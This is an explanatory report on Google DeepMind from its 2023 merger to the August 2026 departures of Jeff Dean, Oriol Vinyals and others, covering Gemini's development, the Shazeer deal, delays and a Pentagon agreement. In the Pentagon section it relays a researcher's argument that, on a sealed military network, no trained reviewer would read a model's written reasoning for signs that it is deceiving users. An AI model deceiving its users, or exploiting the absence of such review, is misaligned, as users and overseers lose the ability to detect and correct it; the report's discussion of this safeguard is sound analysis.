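# Departures from Google DeepMind and the new hires of August 2026

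## How Google's Gemini team was built, 2023 to 2025

Google DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory. It builds Gemini, a family of AI models and the chatbot app that runs on them, and competes with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. In the summer of 2026 the laboratory lost much of its leadership. Two of its best-known researchers left for those rivals in June, and on 5 August Google announced that Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's chief executive since its formation, would stop running it. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was also leaving, to found a company with three Google colleagues, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Later that month Google hired Barret Zoph, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, as vice president of research. The press called the departures an exodus. Whether that word is accurate depends partly on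 the team Google had built over the previous three years and how much it had paid to build it.

### The merger of April 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Google's management declared a "code red", an internal emergency. A chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to click on the advertisements beside search results, and advertising brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue. Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, moved people from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to work on new AI products. Pichai later said that the phrase "code red" was not his, but he did not deny that someone had used it (Fortune, 2023). Google's position was awkward because its own researchers had invented the technology underlying ChatGPT and had already built a chatbot, LaMDA, that could rival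 it.

Google had two AI laboratories at the time. Hassabis had co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it four years later for a reported £400 million, according to The Next Web. DeepMind became known for AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go better than any human, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Google Brain, which Dean had co-founded in California, was part of the company's research division. That division produced the Transformer, the 2017 neural network design that nearly all of today's chatbots use. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reported that people inside Google tended to see DeepMind as a group whose ideas might never reach a product.

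On 20 April 2023 Pichai merged the two as Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. Dean became chief scientist of Google as a whole. Pichai and Hassabis's announcement, *Google DeepMind*, called the post an "elevated role" and put Dean in charge of the most important technical projects, beginning with "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models" (models that handle images and sound as well as text), which became Gemini. Two people familiar with the matter told Alba and Love that Dean was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams. Both accounts can be true, because Dean gave up an organisation but kept the technical direction of the most important project. This is relevant to assessing what Google lost in 2026.

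The merger also moved DeepMind closer to Google's business. Until then, Alphabet, Google's parent company, had counted the laboratory among its "Other Bets", the category for ventures with less immediate impact. From 2023 it counted DeepMind's spending as a corporate cost. A year later, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that Google would move all remaining teams that built large models from Google Research to Google DeepMind.

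### How a model learns after it has learned to predict

In his memo to staff about the merger (Google DeepMind, 2023), Hassabis credited the two teams with advances "from Deep Reinforcement Learning to Transformers", both of which a model such as Gemini needs.

Training starts with the model working through an enormous amount of text and learning to guess each next word. Dean explained to the interviewer Patel, in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, that text is convenient for this because the right answer is already on the page. But a model that can only continue a text is a poor assistant. Given "What is 17 times 24?", it may well produce another arithmetic problem instead of the answer, because that is what comes next on a school worksheet.

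Post-training, which is everything after this stage, turns the predictor into a system that follows instructions, reasons through problems and uses tools. Developers do part of it by giving the model good answers to imitate. In another part, called reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and learns from their scores. For the sum above, the model might write eight solutions. A simple program checks each final figure against 408 and finds that three are correct. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the steps in those three slightly more likely and the steps in the other five slightly less likely. After a great many such problems, the model tends to use methods that work, such as splitting 24 into 20 and 4, although nobody programmed them in.

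AlphaGo improved in a similar way, with wins and losses as its score. The method also suits computer code, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. No program can score essays or advice exactly, so developers rely on people's ratings or on a second model trained to imitate those ratings.

### The people

Three researchers shared the technical leadership of Gemini by late 2024, as co-leads: Dean, Oriol Vinyals and Noam Shazeer.

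Dean joined Google when it had about 25 employees, and he is known for making very large computations run fast. He told Patel about a translation system that won a government contest in the 2000s but took 12 hours to translate a sentence. He spent two or three months working with the team to redesign how the system stored its word statistics, which cut the time to about a tenth of a second. He had written his undergraduate thesis, in 1990, on training neural networks across 32 processors, and later found out that the networks needed about a million times more computing power to be really useful.

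Sanjay Ghemawat had been Jeff Dean's programming partner since Google's early years. They wrote MapReduce, a system for splitting one job among thousands of machines, and much of the other software that Google's data centres came to rely on. Quoc Le was a founding member of Google Brain. In 2014 he, Oriol Vinyals and Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, published a method for using a neural network to turn one sequence of words into another, as in translation. The method was a forerunner of the modern chatbot. Vinyals later moved from Brain to DeepMind, so he had worked at both labs years before they merged. At DeepMind he led AlphaStar, a program that used reinforcement learning to reach grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II.

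Shazeer joined Google at the end of 2000, and the company assigned him Dean as a mentor. He wrote an early spelling corrector for the search engine, left for some years, and came back in 2012 to join Google Brain. He co-wrote the Transformer paper and was a main developer of "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of a large model processes any given word. He left again in 2021 and founded Character.AI with a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, to build their own chatbot. Google had refused to release one that Shazeer had developed, according to Kruppa and Thomas (2024) in *Google Paid $2.7 Billion to Bring Back an AI Genius Who Quit*.

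### What Google paid for Shazeer

Character.AI offers chatbots that imitate historical and fictional characters. Investors had put in $193 million and last valued the company at $1 billion, but by 2024 it was struggling. On 2 August that year it announced that both founders were returning to Google as part of a deal (Bloomberg, *Character.AI Co-Founders Hired by Google in Licensing Deal*, 2024). Google paid for a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology rather than buying the company, and the existing investors sold their shares at a price that valued the business at $2.5 billion. About 30 of some 130 employees went with the founders to work on Gemini, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, and those who stayed stopped developing their own models. Within weeks Shazeer was a technical lead of Gemini alongside Dean and Vinyals, according to CRN's *Google Puts Character.AI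 Co-founder On Gemini*.

Kruppa and Thomas put the cost at $2.7 billion. Google got a licence and a research team as well as Shazeer, and a large part of the money must have gone to shareholders, of whom Shazeer, as a founder, was one. Tangermann's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion to Get a Single AI Researcher Back* nevertheless treats the whole sum as the price of one man, and Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, wondered aloud whether Shazeer was "20 times as good as other people". Treating the licence as worthless and dividing the sum equally among the roughly 32 people who moved gives about $84 million each, but an equal division is surely wrong, since Google made Shazeer's return a condition of the deal. The figure is evidence that Google would pay billions for a package in which he was indispensable, but nobody outside the company can work out how much of that was for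 him.

Axios reported in *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) that he left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after Google's deal with Character.AI. Sisco (2025) reported in *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots* that the US Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the deal to avoid a formal merger review. The inquiry was at an early stage, and officials had not accused Google of wrongdoing in it. Google's spokesperson pointed out that the company held no stake in Character.AI.

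### Pay in shares

Few researchers change employers through a deal of this kind. Most researchers are paid partly in shares, and what those shares might become worth can matter more to them than salary. An employer typically promises a set number of shares and hands them over in instalments, often over four years, so anyone who resigns early forfeits the rest. At a listed company such as Alphabet, each instalment is close to cash because the employee can usually sell it at once at a public price. Shares in a private company are much harder to turn into cash, because they have no public price and staff can generally sell only when the company arranges it. If the company fails, staff may get nothing for them.

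In exchange, private shares often have more room to rise. Alphabet was approaching a market value of $4 trillion in late November 2025 (Bergen and Purnell, 2025, *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now 'fully awake'*). For its shares to triple, investors would have to value the company at $12 trillion, while shares in a hypothetical laboratory worth $100 billion would triple at a valuation of $300 billion, assuming neither company issued new shares. Staff can turn such a gain into money after a stock market listing (an initial public offering, or IPO) by selling their shares to the public, usually after a waiting period. Private shares can also jump in value without a listing. Character.AI's investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price at the company's last funding round.

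The difference is one of degree, since Alphabet's own value had grown by nearly $1 trillion, or about a third, in the six weeks since mid-October, and a newly listed company's value can also fall. Still, the prospect of a listing was attracting staff by the time Shazeer moved. *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026) reported that OpenAI was then preparing to list, and *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes one Google DeepMind employee describing "a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs". Google responded by giving some staff large retention and equity bonuses.

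### From one code red to another

The merged laboratory did not catch up quickly. Google released the first Gemini model in December 2023. A public outcry over historically inaccurate images followed, and the company admitted it had "missed the mark". The AI summaries it added to search results included advice to eat glue and rocks. Google co-founder Sergey Brin had by then come out of retirement to work on AI. Fortune (2026) recounted that in February 2025 he advised staff to come in at least five times a week and called 60 hours the "sweet spot" of productivity.

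The models did improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro led LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, for more than six months. Google released its successor, Gemini 3, on 18 November 2025 and added it to its search engine the same day, the first time it had done so with a new Gemini model. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) reported first place on LMArena and a top score of 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. These were Google's own announcements, but Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, later confirmed to Nolan that a Google model had been on top "for a brief moment".

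Hassabis and colleagues made more modest claims about coding. Gemini 3 came first in a ranking for web development. They reported a score of 76.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well a model repairs real software. That was far above Gemini 2.5 Pro but slightly below Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

On 1 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a code red of his own. He called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The situation differed somewhat from 2022. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that its leaders used the phrase whenever they wanted everyone on a single goal. ChatGPT also remained far ahead,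 with 800 million weekly users against the Gemini app's 650 million monthly users. The real gap was wider than those numbers suggest, because a monthly count includes occasional visitors whom a weekly count misses.

OpenAI also had trouble keeping its researchers that year. Goldman (2025) pointed out in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that dozens of its leading people had gone to Meta or to Thinking Machines, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Bergen and Purnell wrote in the same weeks that Hassabis had helped Google keep key engineers despite multimillion-dollar offers from rivals.

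## April to July 2026: late models and the first departures

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, three months after Gemini 3, but by spring its rivals were ahead in coding. Their best products were agents that could take a programmer's description of a fault or new feature, edit the files, run the tests and correct their own mistakes with little supervision. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) reported that Google's leaders were anxious about falling behind and that concern was growing especially at Google DeepMind. The company was trying to combine some of its coding projects. It had also formed a coding "strike team" in which Sergey Brin and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's technology chief, were directly involved, according to Shao's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). On 27 April, a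 dispute over military work became public.

### The Pentagon agreement

Google's limits on military work had loosened over several years. When it bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised that the military would never use the laboratory's AI. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google gave up the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It removed both prohibitions in February 2025, and Demis Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change.

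In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products.

*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes how Alex Turner, a research scientist on Google DeepMind's safety team, tried to keep Google from accepting the Pentagon's terms. Turner thought Google would not care if 100 research engineers quit, because a few nearly irreplaceable people drove its AI teams. He thought ten of those people might be enough to change its mind, or perhaps Jeff Dean alone. Dean and Hassabis had both signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

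About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to intervene. In March Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, though Google did not sign one. He and Turner had lunch on 17 March. Turner had written a 25-page proposal for contract limits, which called for a review body to advise on sensitive contracts and report any executive overrides to the company's AI staff each year. He suggested that Dean lead this body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but Turner never received an evaluation.

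On 27 April the press reported that Google had signed an agreement with the US Department of Defense. It lets the department use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to daily.dev's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Nolan reported that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made similar deals. Google's contract contains wording about what "should not" happen, but Turner pointed out that this wording is not binding and judged the terms weaker than OpenAI's. Andreas Kirsch, another research scientist at the laboratory, called the restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

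Turner inferred from the lack of binding limits that Dean had never threatened to resign. Turner was guessing about conversations he did not hear, and Dean may have pressed Sundar Pichai hard and lost.

More than 580 Google employees signed an open letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work. They included over 20 directors and senior DeepMind researchers, according to daily.dev. Nolan writes that the letter came after the deal, but Turner remembers signing it the weekend before the news broke, and daily.dev reports that the deal became public only hours after the letter did. So the signatories were probably trying to prevent a deal, although Google may already have made it. Google had well over 100,000 employees, and Nolan found that many of them hardly noticed the deal.

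The letter's main argument was about monitoring. When an ordinary business uses Gemini, its requests travel to Google's computers, where Google can check them for misuse. A classified network has no connection to the outside world, so Google would have only the Pentagon's assurances. Managers told staff that the military would get only "API access", meaning its software could send Gemini requests and receive answers. Turner guessed that Google would install servers inside a sealed military data centre. The managers' description would then be accurate, but Google would still see none of the requests.

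Turner also thought this arrangement would weaken a safeguard against the model itself. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and trained reviewers can read it for signs that a model is deceiving its users. He argued that nobody with that training would read it in a sealed data centre unless the military built the expertise.

According to Turner, Hassabis defended Google's position by arguing that the company needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. Hassabis also said that Google's principles had not changed, because it still asked whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. Turner answered that a principle is a commitment made in advance, and that nobody can break a rule of deciding case by case. He acknowledged that Google had stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, so its reviewers could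 block some projects. But reviewers need to know how the customer will use the model to weigh benefits against harms, and Google generally would not know this on a classified network. This is a serious objection to the agreement even for someone who accepts Hassabis's view of governments.

### The union bid in London

The agreement was the final straw for a group of staff in London, who began trying to unionise in May. Fortune (2026) reported on 5 May that they were considering research strikes, in which employees would stop working on core products such as the Gemini assistant. An employee who knew of the plans hoped the union would help Google's leaders "grow a spine" about values they had publicly endorsed. Nolan describes the bid as the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI laboratory and traces it to the removal of the weapons pledge in 2025.

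Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and instead offered talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service. Recognition would have meant agreeing to bargain with the union. By August the two sides had clashed over which employees the union would represent. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that the process was at an early stage and that the company would continue to negotiate in good faith.

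### A flagship for June

Google makes Gemini models in several sizes. Flash models are small, fast and cheap, while the larger Pro models are flagships meant to compete with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. In May, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash at Google I/O, its annual developer conference, and promised that 3.5 Pro would follow "next month". Staff were already using the Pro model, according to Google's *Gemini 3.5*.

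By Google's own measurements, 3.5 Flash beat the February flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on demanding tests of coding and agent work. It also produced text four times as fast as other frontier models. This made the next flagship harder to justify, because customers would have little reason to pay for a large model only slightly better than a small one. Shao, citing The Wall Street Journal, wrote that Google discarded internal candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash.

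Flash did less well in independent rankings. On 24 May it was ninth for text and tenth for web development on the voting site Arena (formerly LMArena). Versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus held the top three places in both lists, according to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*. Voters placed Flash first in mathematics but 31st in coding.

A month later Kahn (2026) wrote in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* that Google's two best models often fell outside the top five on various leaderboards. They had dropped behind models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratories Zhipu AI and MiniMax. In August Micah Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis told Nolan that Google's strongest available model was Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July. On his firm's index of overall performance, it ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one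 or two Chinese laboratories, which put Google sixth or seventh among developers. These comparisons often set a small Google model against its rivals' largest ones, but Google had no newer large model to compare.

June ended without Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google had lost one of the model family's three technical leaders in the middle of the month.

### Shazeer, Jumper and the AlphaFold researchers

Noam Shazeer, a vice president of engineering and Gemini co-lead, announced on 17 June that he was leaving for OpenAI. Dey and Cai (2026) described the move as a surprise in *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*. Shazeer wrote that he was "incredibly proud" of the team at Google and that the decision had been difficult, according to Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026). Google thanked him for his "meaningful contributions".

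Two days later John Jumper, a senior research scientist, said he was joining Anthropic after nearly nine years at Google DeepMind (Singh, 2026, *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). He called the laboratory a "special place". Hassabis, his fellow Nobel laureate, thanked him for an "extraordinary partnership" (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind loses another top AI researcher*).

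Neither man had publicly given a reason for leaving when Kahn wrote about them the following week. Shazeer's departure left Gemini with two technical leaders, Dean and Oriol Vinyals. Jumper was best known for AlphaFold, and although he was interested in using language models as tools for science, his departure was mainly a loss to Google's scientific research. Anthropic planned to do more in biology.

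Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, left London for Anthropic. Nolan reported their moves in August but did not give exact dates or reasons. Axios observed in June that one major departure can lead to others. Three people from the same project joining the same rival would fit that pattern, but without the dates it is unclear who followed whom.

David Silver, one of DeepMind's first employees and a leading expert on reinforcement learning, had left earlier to found his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) reported that Meta had also hired a number of prominent Google researchers in recent months, but did not name them.

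Other laboratories were losing people too. Barret Zoph left OpenAI in the same week as Shazeer's and Jumper's announcements, and Google would hire him in August. The chipmaker Nvidia took on the team behind the start-up Essential AI, including Ashish Vaswani, one of Shazeer's co-authors on the Transformer paper.

Alphabet's shares fell by more than 5% on Monday 22 June, which Kahn attributed to the two departures. At their lowest that day they were down more than 7%, a loss of over $200 billion in market value, according to Huxiu's *Hassabis卸任，Jeff Dean离职创业，谷歌的军心散了* (2026). The timing supports Kahn's explanation, but Fortune reported at about the same time that markets had tumbled worldwide after the US central bank reset investors' expectations. The departures may therefore account for only part of the fall.

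### The resignations over the Pentagon agreement

Turner also resigned in June, after more than two years at the laboratory. He wrote that he might have stayed a few more months if Google had not signed, but that once it had, he "just couldn't do any more work". He had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his account a few weeks later.

He knew of only one other person who had left over the agreement. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, said that management had "lost its moral compass" and began working out his notice in mid-June. Telecom Live's *Google promised never to build AI weapons* quotes him calling his departure "unavoidable". Google lost a senior engineer when Mayrhofer resigned, but he worked on phones and tablets, not on the Gemini team.

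Axios wrote in July that top talent had left Google citing its ties with the US military. There is no public evidence that the best-known researchers left for this reason, since Shazeer and Jumper gave none. But Turner couldn't have known everyone's motives, and people who object to a contract may prefer to leave quietly. Anonymous sources told Axios that the agreement often came up in exit interviews (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026). Google disputed that people were leaving in large numbers because of it. It said it had lost a smaller share of its AI staff in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered AI jobs accepted.

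### July: more Flash models, still no Pro

On 16 July Bloomberg reported, based on interviews with ten current and former employees, that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule because it had fallen short of internal goals, particularly in coding. Google had changed the training data in late June to improve the model's coding, but one of the ten said the results were disappointing, according to The Next Web's *Google's next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*. Li, in *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance*, inferred from the timing that Google had partly restarted development after the May conference. If so, Google was preparing to sell a different version in July from the one its staff were using in May.

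Google answered that it was "shipping quickly across a wide range of models" and was testing 3.5 Pro with partners. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 3% after the report, Babu wrote for Reuters.

Because of the delay, Google could not take advantage of a period when the US government was holding up both of its main rivals. Anthropic had disabled its two most advanced models for all users after an export order on 12 June, and the government did not lift the restrictions until late in the month. OpenAI had postponed GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it in the second week of July.

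Gemini 3.5 Pro also missed a mid-July deadline. Nolan counts three missed deadlines but identifies only the ones in June and July. The third may be the May conference, where many people had expected Google to release the upgrade, according to The Next Web.

On 21 July Google released three more small models. Gemini 3.6 Flash was a cheaper successor to 3.5 Flash and scored 49% on DeepSWE, a test of software work, up from 3.5 Flash's 37%. 3.5 Flash-Lite was for simple tasks in large volumes. 3.5 Flash Cyber, which finds and repairs security flaws, was available only to governments and selected partners. In *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*, Google said it would release 3.5 Pro widely "as soon as it's ready", this time without naming a month. Google had also begun the first stage of training Gemini 4.

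Pichai faced questions about the delay on Alphabet's earnings call the next day. He said Google was still at the frontier in many respects but needed to improve at coding, including coding by agents (Sophia and Cai, *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race*). He spoke mostly about Flash, which he called a "workhorse", and said people would be pleased with Gemini 4.

The rest of Google's business was doing better than its flagship model. Cloud revenue had grown 82% in a year, while analysts had expected 64%. Alphabet's shares still fell more than 3% after the market closed, and more than 7% at one point on the next trading day, according to Huxiu. The models were only one possible cause. On the same day, Alphabet had raised its planned capital spending for the year to between $195 billion and $205 billion and reported negative free cash flow for the first time, meaning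 its operations brought in less cash than it spent on data centres and other investments.

The damage looks smaller over a longer period. Just before the results, Alphabet's shares were about 9% below their late-April level but still up nearly 13% for the year, Sophia and Singh reported in *Alphabet's Gemini delay, spending worries loom over earnings*. Only one of the other six companies in the "Magnificent Seven" group of technology giants had done better.

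In the week of the results, one Google DeepMind employee told Axios, "We're behind." Google had not released Gemini 3.5 Pro by the end of July, and its website still described the model as "coming soon" in early September.

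## 5 August 2026: who left and who took over

On Wednesday 5 August, two weeks after Alphabet's earnings call, Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis told Google DeepMind's staff that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive. It was the end of the working day in London, where he is based. Minutes later, Nolan reported, news broke that Jeff Dean and several other prominent researchers were leaving Google altogether. Most staff learned of the change only as it became public, according to *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026).

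Google published Pichai's and Hassabis's memos the same day in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. They presented the changes as a way to speed up a company that was already doing well. The Gemini app had passed 950 million monthly users, and Flash was in high demand. Pichai wrote that Google was "super focused on the areas where we need to improve" but did not name them. Neither man mentioned the overdue Gemini 3.5 Pro. Hassabis wrote of "great progress" on new models and named only Gemini 4.

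Six people changed jobs or left:

| | Before 5 August | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of Google DeepMind and of Isomorphic Labs | Chair of Google DeepMind, chief scientist of Alphabet, still chief executive of Isomorphic Labs |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Technology chief of Google DeepMind, under Hassabis, and chief AI architect of Google, under Pichai | Senior vice president in charge of Google DeepMind and still chief AI architect, under Pichai alone |
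| Jeff Dean | Chief scientist of Google and Gemini co-lead | Left Google |
| Oriol Vinyals | Vice president at Google DeepMind and Gemini co-lead | Left Google |
| Quoc Le | Researcher, a founding member of Google Brain | Left Google |
| Sanjay Ghemawat | Google Senior Fellow, one of the company's highest engineering ranks | Left Google |

### Hassabis's new role

Hassabis gave artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task, as his reason for changing jobs. He wrote that he had worked towards it all his life, that it now felt "close at hand", and that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture". He also planned to spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing such a role.

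An Alphabet spokesperson told Cai (*Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*) that Hassabis would work on research and strategy concerning AGI's effects on society and have few direct reports. Alphabet had created the title of chief scientist for him. The title resembles Dean's old one, chief scientist of Google, but neither memo presented Hassabis as Dean's successor.

The title of chair is harder to interpret because Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, whereas the chair of an independent company leads a board that can dismiss the chief executive. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* pointed out that the laboratory had not previously had a chairman separate from its executive leadership. Its new head answers to Pichai, and a Google spokesperson told Cai that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions. Hassabis's role is therefore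 advisory, though he can still influence the laboratory through his standing and his access to Pichai.

Staff in London wondered whether Hassabis had been promoted or demoted. One engineer told Nolan that reactions were "very mixed" and that some colleagues thought the role might end with him leaving entirely. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu tried to reassure staff at a meeting of the whole laboratory on 6 August, saying that daily work would stay the same. Hassabis also gave a talk there on how AI could advance science and change society.

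In practice he had already given up much of the job. Two people familiar with his thinking said he had increasingly left the Gemini models and the consumer AI strategy to Kavukcuoglu (Albergotti, 2026, *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*). Two of Cai's sources said he began withdrawing much earlier, shortly after he got Gemini off the ground in 2023. Hassabis's own memo broadly supports this. He wrote that the models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while".

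Albergotti's sources said that nobody had pushed Hassabis out. They said he found little satisfaction in being a technology executive and preferred to think as a scientist. People who know his thinking are likely to give his side, but less sympathetic colleagues had described similar priorities. Some of them told Reuters in 2025 that he often put science ahead of making money for Google, and three said he had made winning a Nobel Prize a business objective for DeepMind. Insiders also said he had opposed projects that could have brought in revenue. His allies at Google denied that he neglected the business. Hassabis may well have wanted to leave at a time when Pichai wanted someone more commercial, in which case it is hard to say whether he left entirely by choice.

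### What Kavukcuoglu took over

Pichai's memo put Kavukcuoglu in charge of four things:

- the development of the Gemini models, including Gemini 4
- frontier AI research
- the Gemini app
- the teams that serve outside developers who build on Google's models

He also kept his company-wide post as chief AI architect, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind* noted. At the meeting on 6 August, he and Hassabis told staff that several nontechnical teams would move from Google DeepMind into Google's corporate structure, according to two of Cai's sources.

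Google did not appoint a new chief executive of DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu's title is senior vice president, and some employees told Axios that they saw the lower title as a sign that the once-independent laboratory was losing influence within Google. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that the laboratory would keep its separate leadership and its autonomy in research. The title alone doesn't show whether the laboratory is losing influence, because Hassabis also relied on Google's money and computers while he was chief executive, and he had worked inside the larger company since 2014.

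Several reports described the change as a promotion to senior vice president, but Kavukcuoglu had held that rank for more than a year. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) said in June 2025 that he would become a senior vice president and report directly to Pichai in the new post of chief AI architect. For the next 14 months he therefore had two bosses, Pichai for his work across Google and Hassabis for his work at the laboratory. In August 2026 he gained formal control of the laboratory and stopped reporting to Hassabis.

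### His career

Kavukcuoglu is a Turkish-born engineer who studied at New York University under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. He had spent 13 years at DeepMind, where he started the deep learning team, according to *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026). Pichai's memo credited him with leading work on two of DeepMind's early successes, DQN and WaveNet.

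DQN learned to play old Atari games using only the screen image and the score. A neural network estimated how many points would eventually follow each possible joystick move, and the program usually chose the move with the highest estimate. Training corrected the network when the results differed from its estimates. WaveNet generated speech by producing the sound wave in thousands of tiny slices per second, predicting each slice from the ones before it. Gemini's training combines reinforcement learning, as in DQN, with prediction, as in WaveNet.

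He later became the laboratory's technology chief. As chief AI architect, he was assigned to build Gemini into products across Google, and he moved from London to the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California, for the job. Five people told Cai that he had taken over the development of the Gemini models more than a year before the August announcement. Four said that he became central to deciding Gemini's direction while some other leaders lost influence, and one of them said he had Sergey Brin's support. A source told Axios that he had handled Google's complicated internal politics well.

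Senior leaders at Google Cloud, the division that rents computing power and AI models to businesses, cheered Kavukcuoglu's appointment, a person with direct knowledge told Cai. He had worked with them more directly than Hassabis had, and they expected him to make Gemini more of a commercial product. They also hoped for fewer disputes with the laboratory over Google's AI chips, which were in short supply. LeCun called Kavukcuoglu a great engineer who had acquired rare skill in managing research, according to Constantin.

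Kavukcuoglu wrote in his own memo that his main concern was a clear path to delivering "our ambitious Gemini roadmap" (quoted in Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*). He told staff they had to work with "absolute intention and velocity".

### The four who left

Four people left Google on 5 August. Hassabis was not among them, because he gave up his job as chief executive of Google DeepMind but still works at Google and advises his successor. Much of the coverage treated his change of job and Dean's resignation as one event. The Decoder's headline was *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*, and Tech Brew's *Google’s AI godfathers are logging off* listed both announcements among the recent exits from Google.

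Pichai named only two of them, Dean and Ghemawat. His memo said they were starting a public benefit corporation with Google as a founding investor, and he named the same two in a post on X. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind shakeup*, noticed that by the end of the day the new company, Discovery Loop, had a website listing four founders: Dean, Ghemawat, Le and Vinyals. Radical Ventures, an investor in the company, names the same four on its *Discovery Loop* page.

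Pichai gave no reason for leaving two people out. The omission of Vinyals mattered most, because his X profile described him as "Gemini co-lead". Dean's LinkedIn page listed him as "Gemini overall co-technical lead". Pichai praised Dean for his work on early search infrastructure and neural networks but did not mention that he was a leader of Gemini. Hassabis did not mention Dean at all. The two memos told employees that the models were in good hands with "the leads" but did not disclose that two of those leads were resigning that day.

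Noam Shazeer had gone to OpenAI in June, so all three of Gemini's technical co-leads had now left within two months. Constantin counted Kavukcuoglu as a co-lead and therefore wrote that one remained at Google. The term reasonably describes his authority over the models, but he was not one of the three technical co-leads.

It is less clear how much of the daily work Dean still led. Albergotti wrote that he had few direct reports and did not run a major division. According to The Information, people inside Google said he had become less central to Gemini, although employees still revered him. An online profile cannot disprove that, since people often leave old titles in place. But having few direct reports is weak evidence that Dean had little influence, because he had led Gemini without managing large teams from the start.

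Three of Cai's sources said that staff under some of the departing leaders had been unusually free to do research not directly related to training Gemini. Google did not immediately tell these staff what would happen to their teams and projects.

Vinyals explained his decision in a cheerful farewell on X. He wrote that he had come to Google 13 years earlier after "a quick email exchange" with Dean, and that Dean was now "challenging me to take the next leap".

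### Were the announcements connected?

A Google spokesperson told Axios that the two moves were not connected, though the company announced them on the same day. Alphabet did not explain to Cai what had prompted them or why they coincided.

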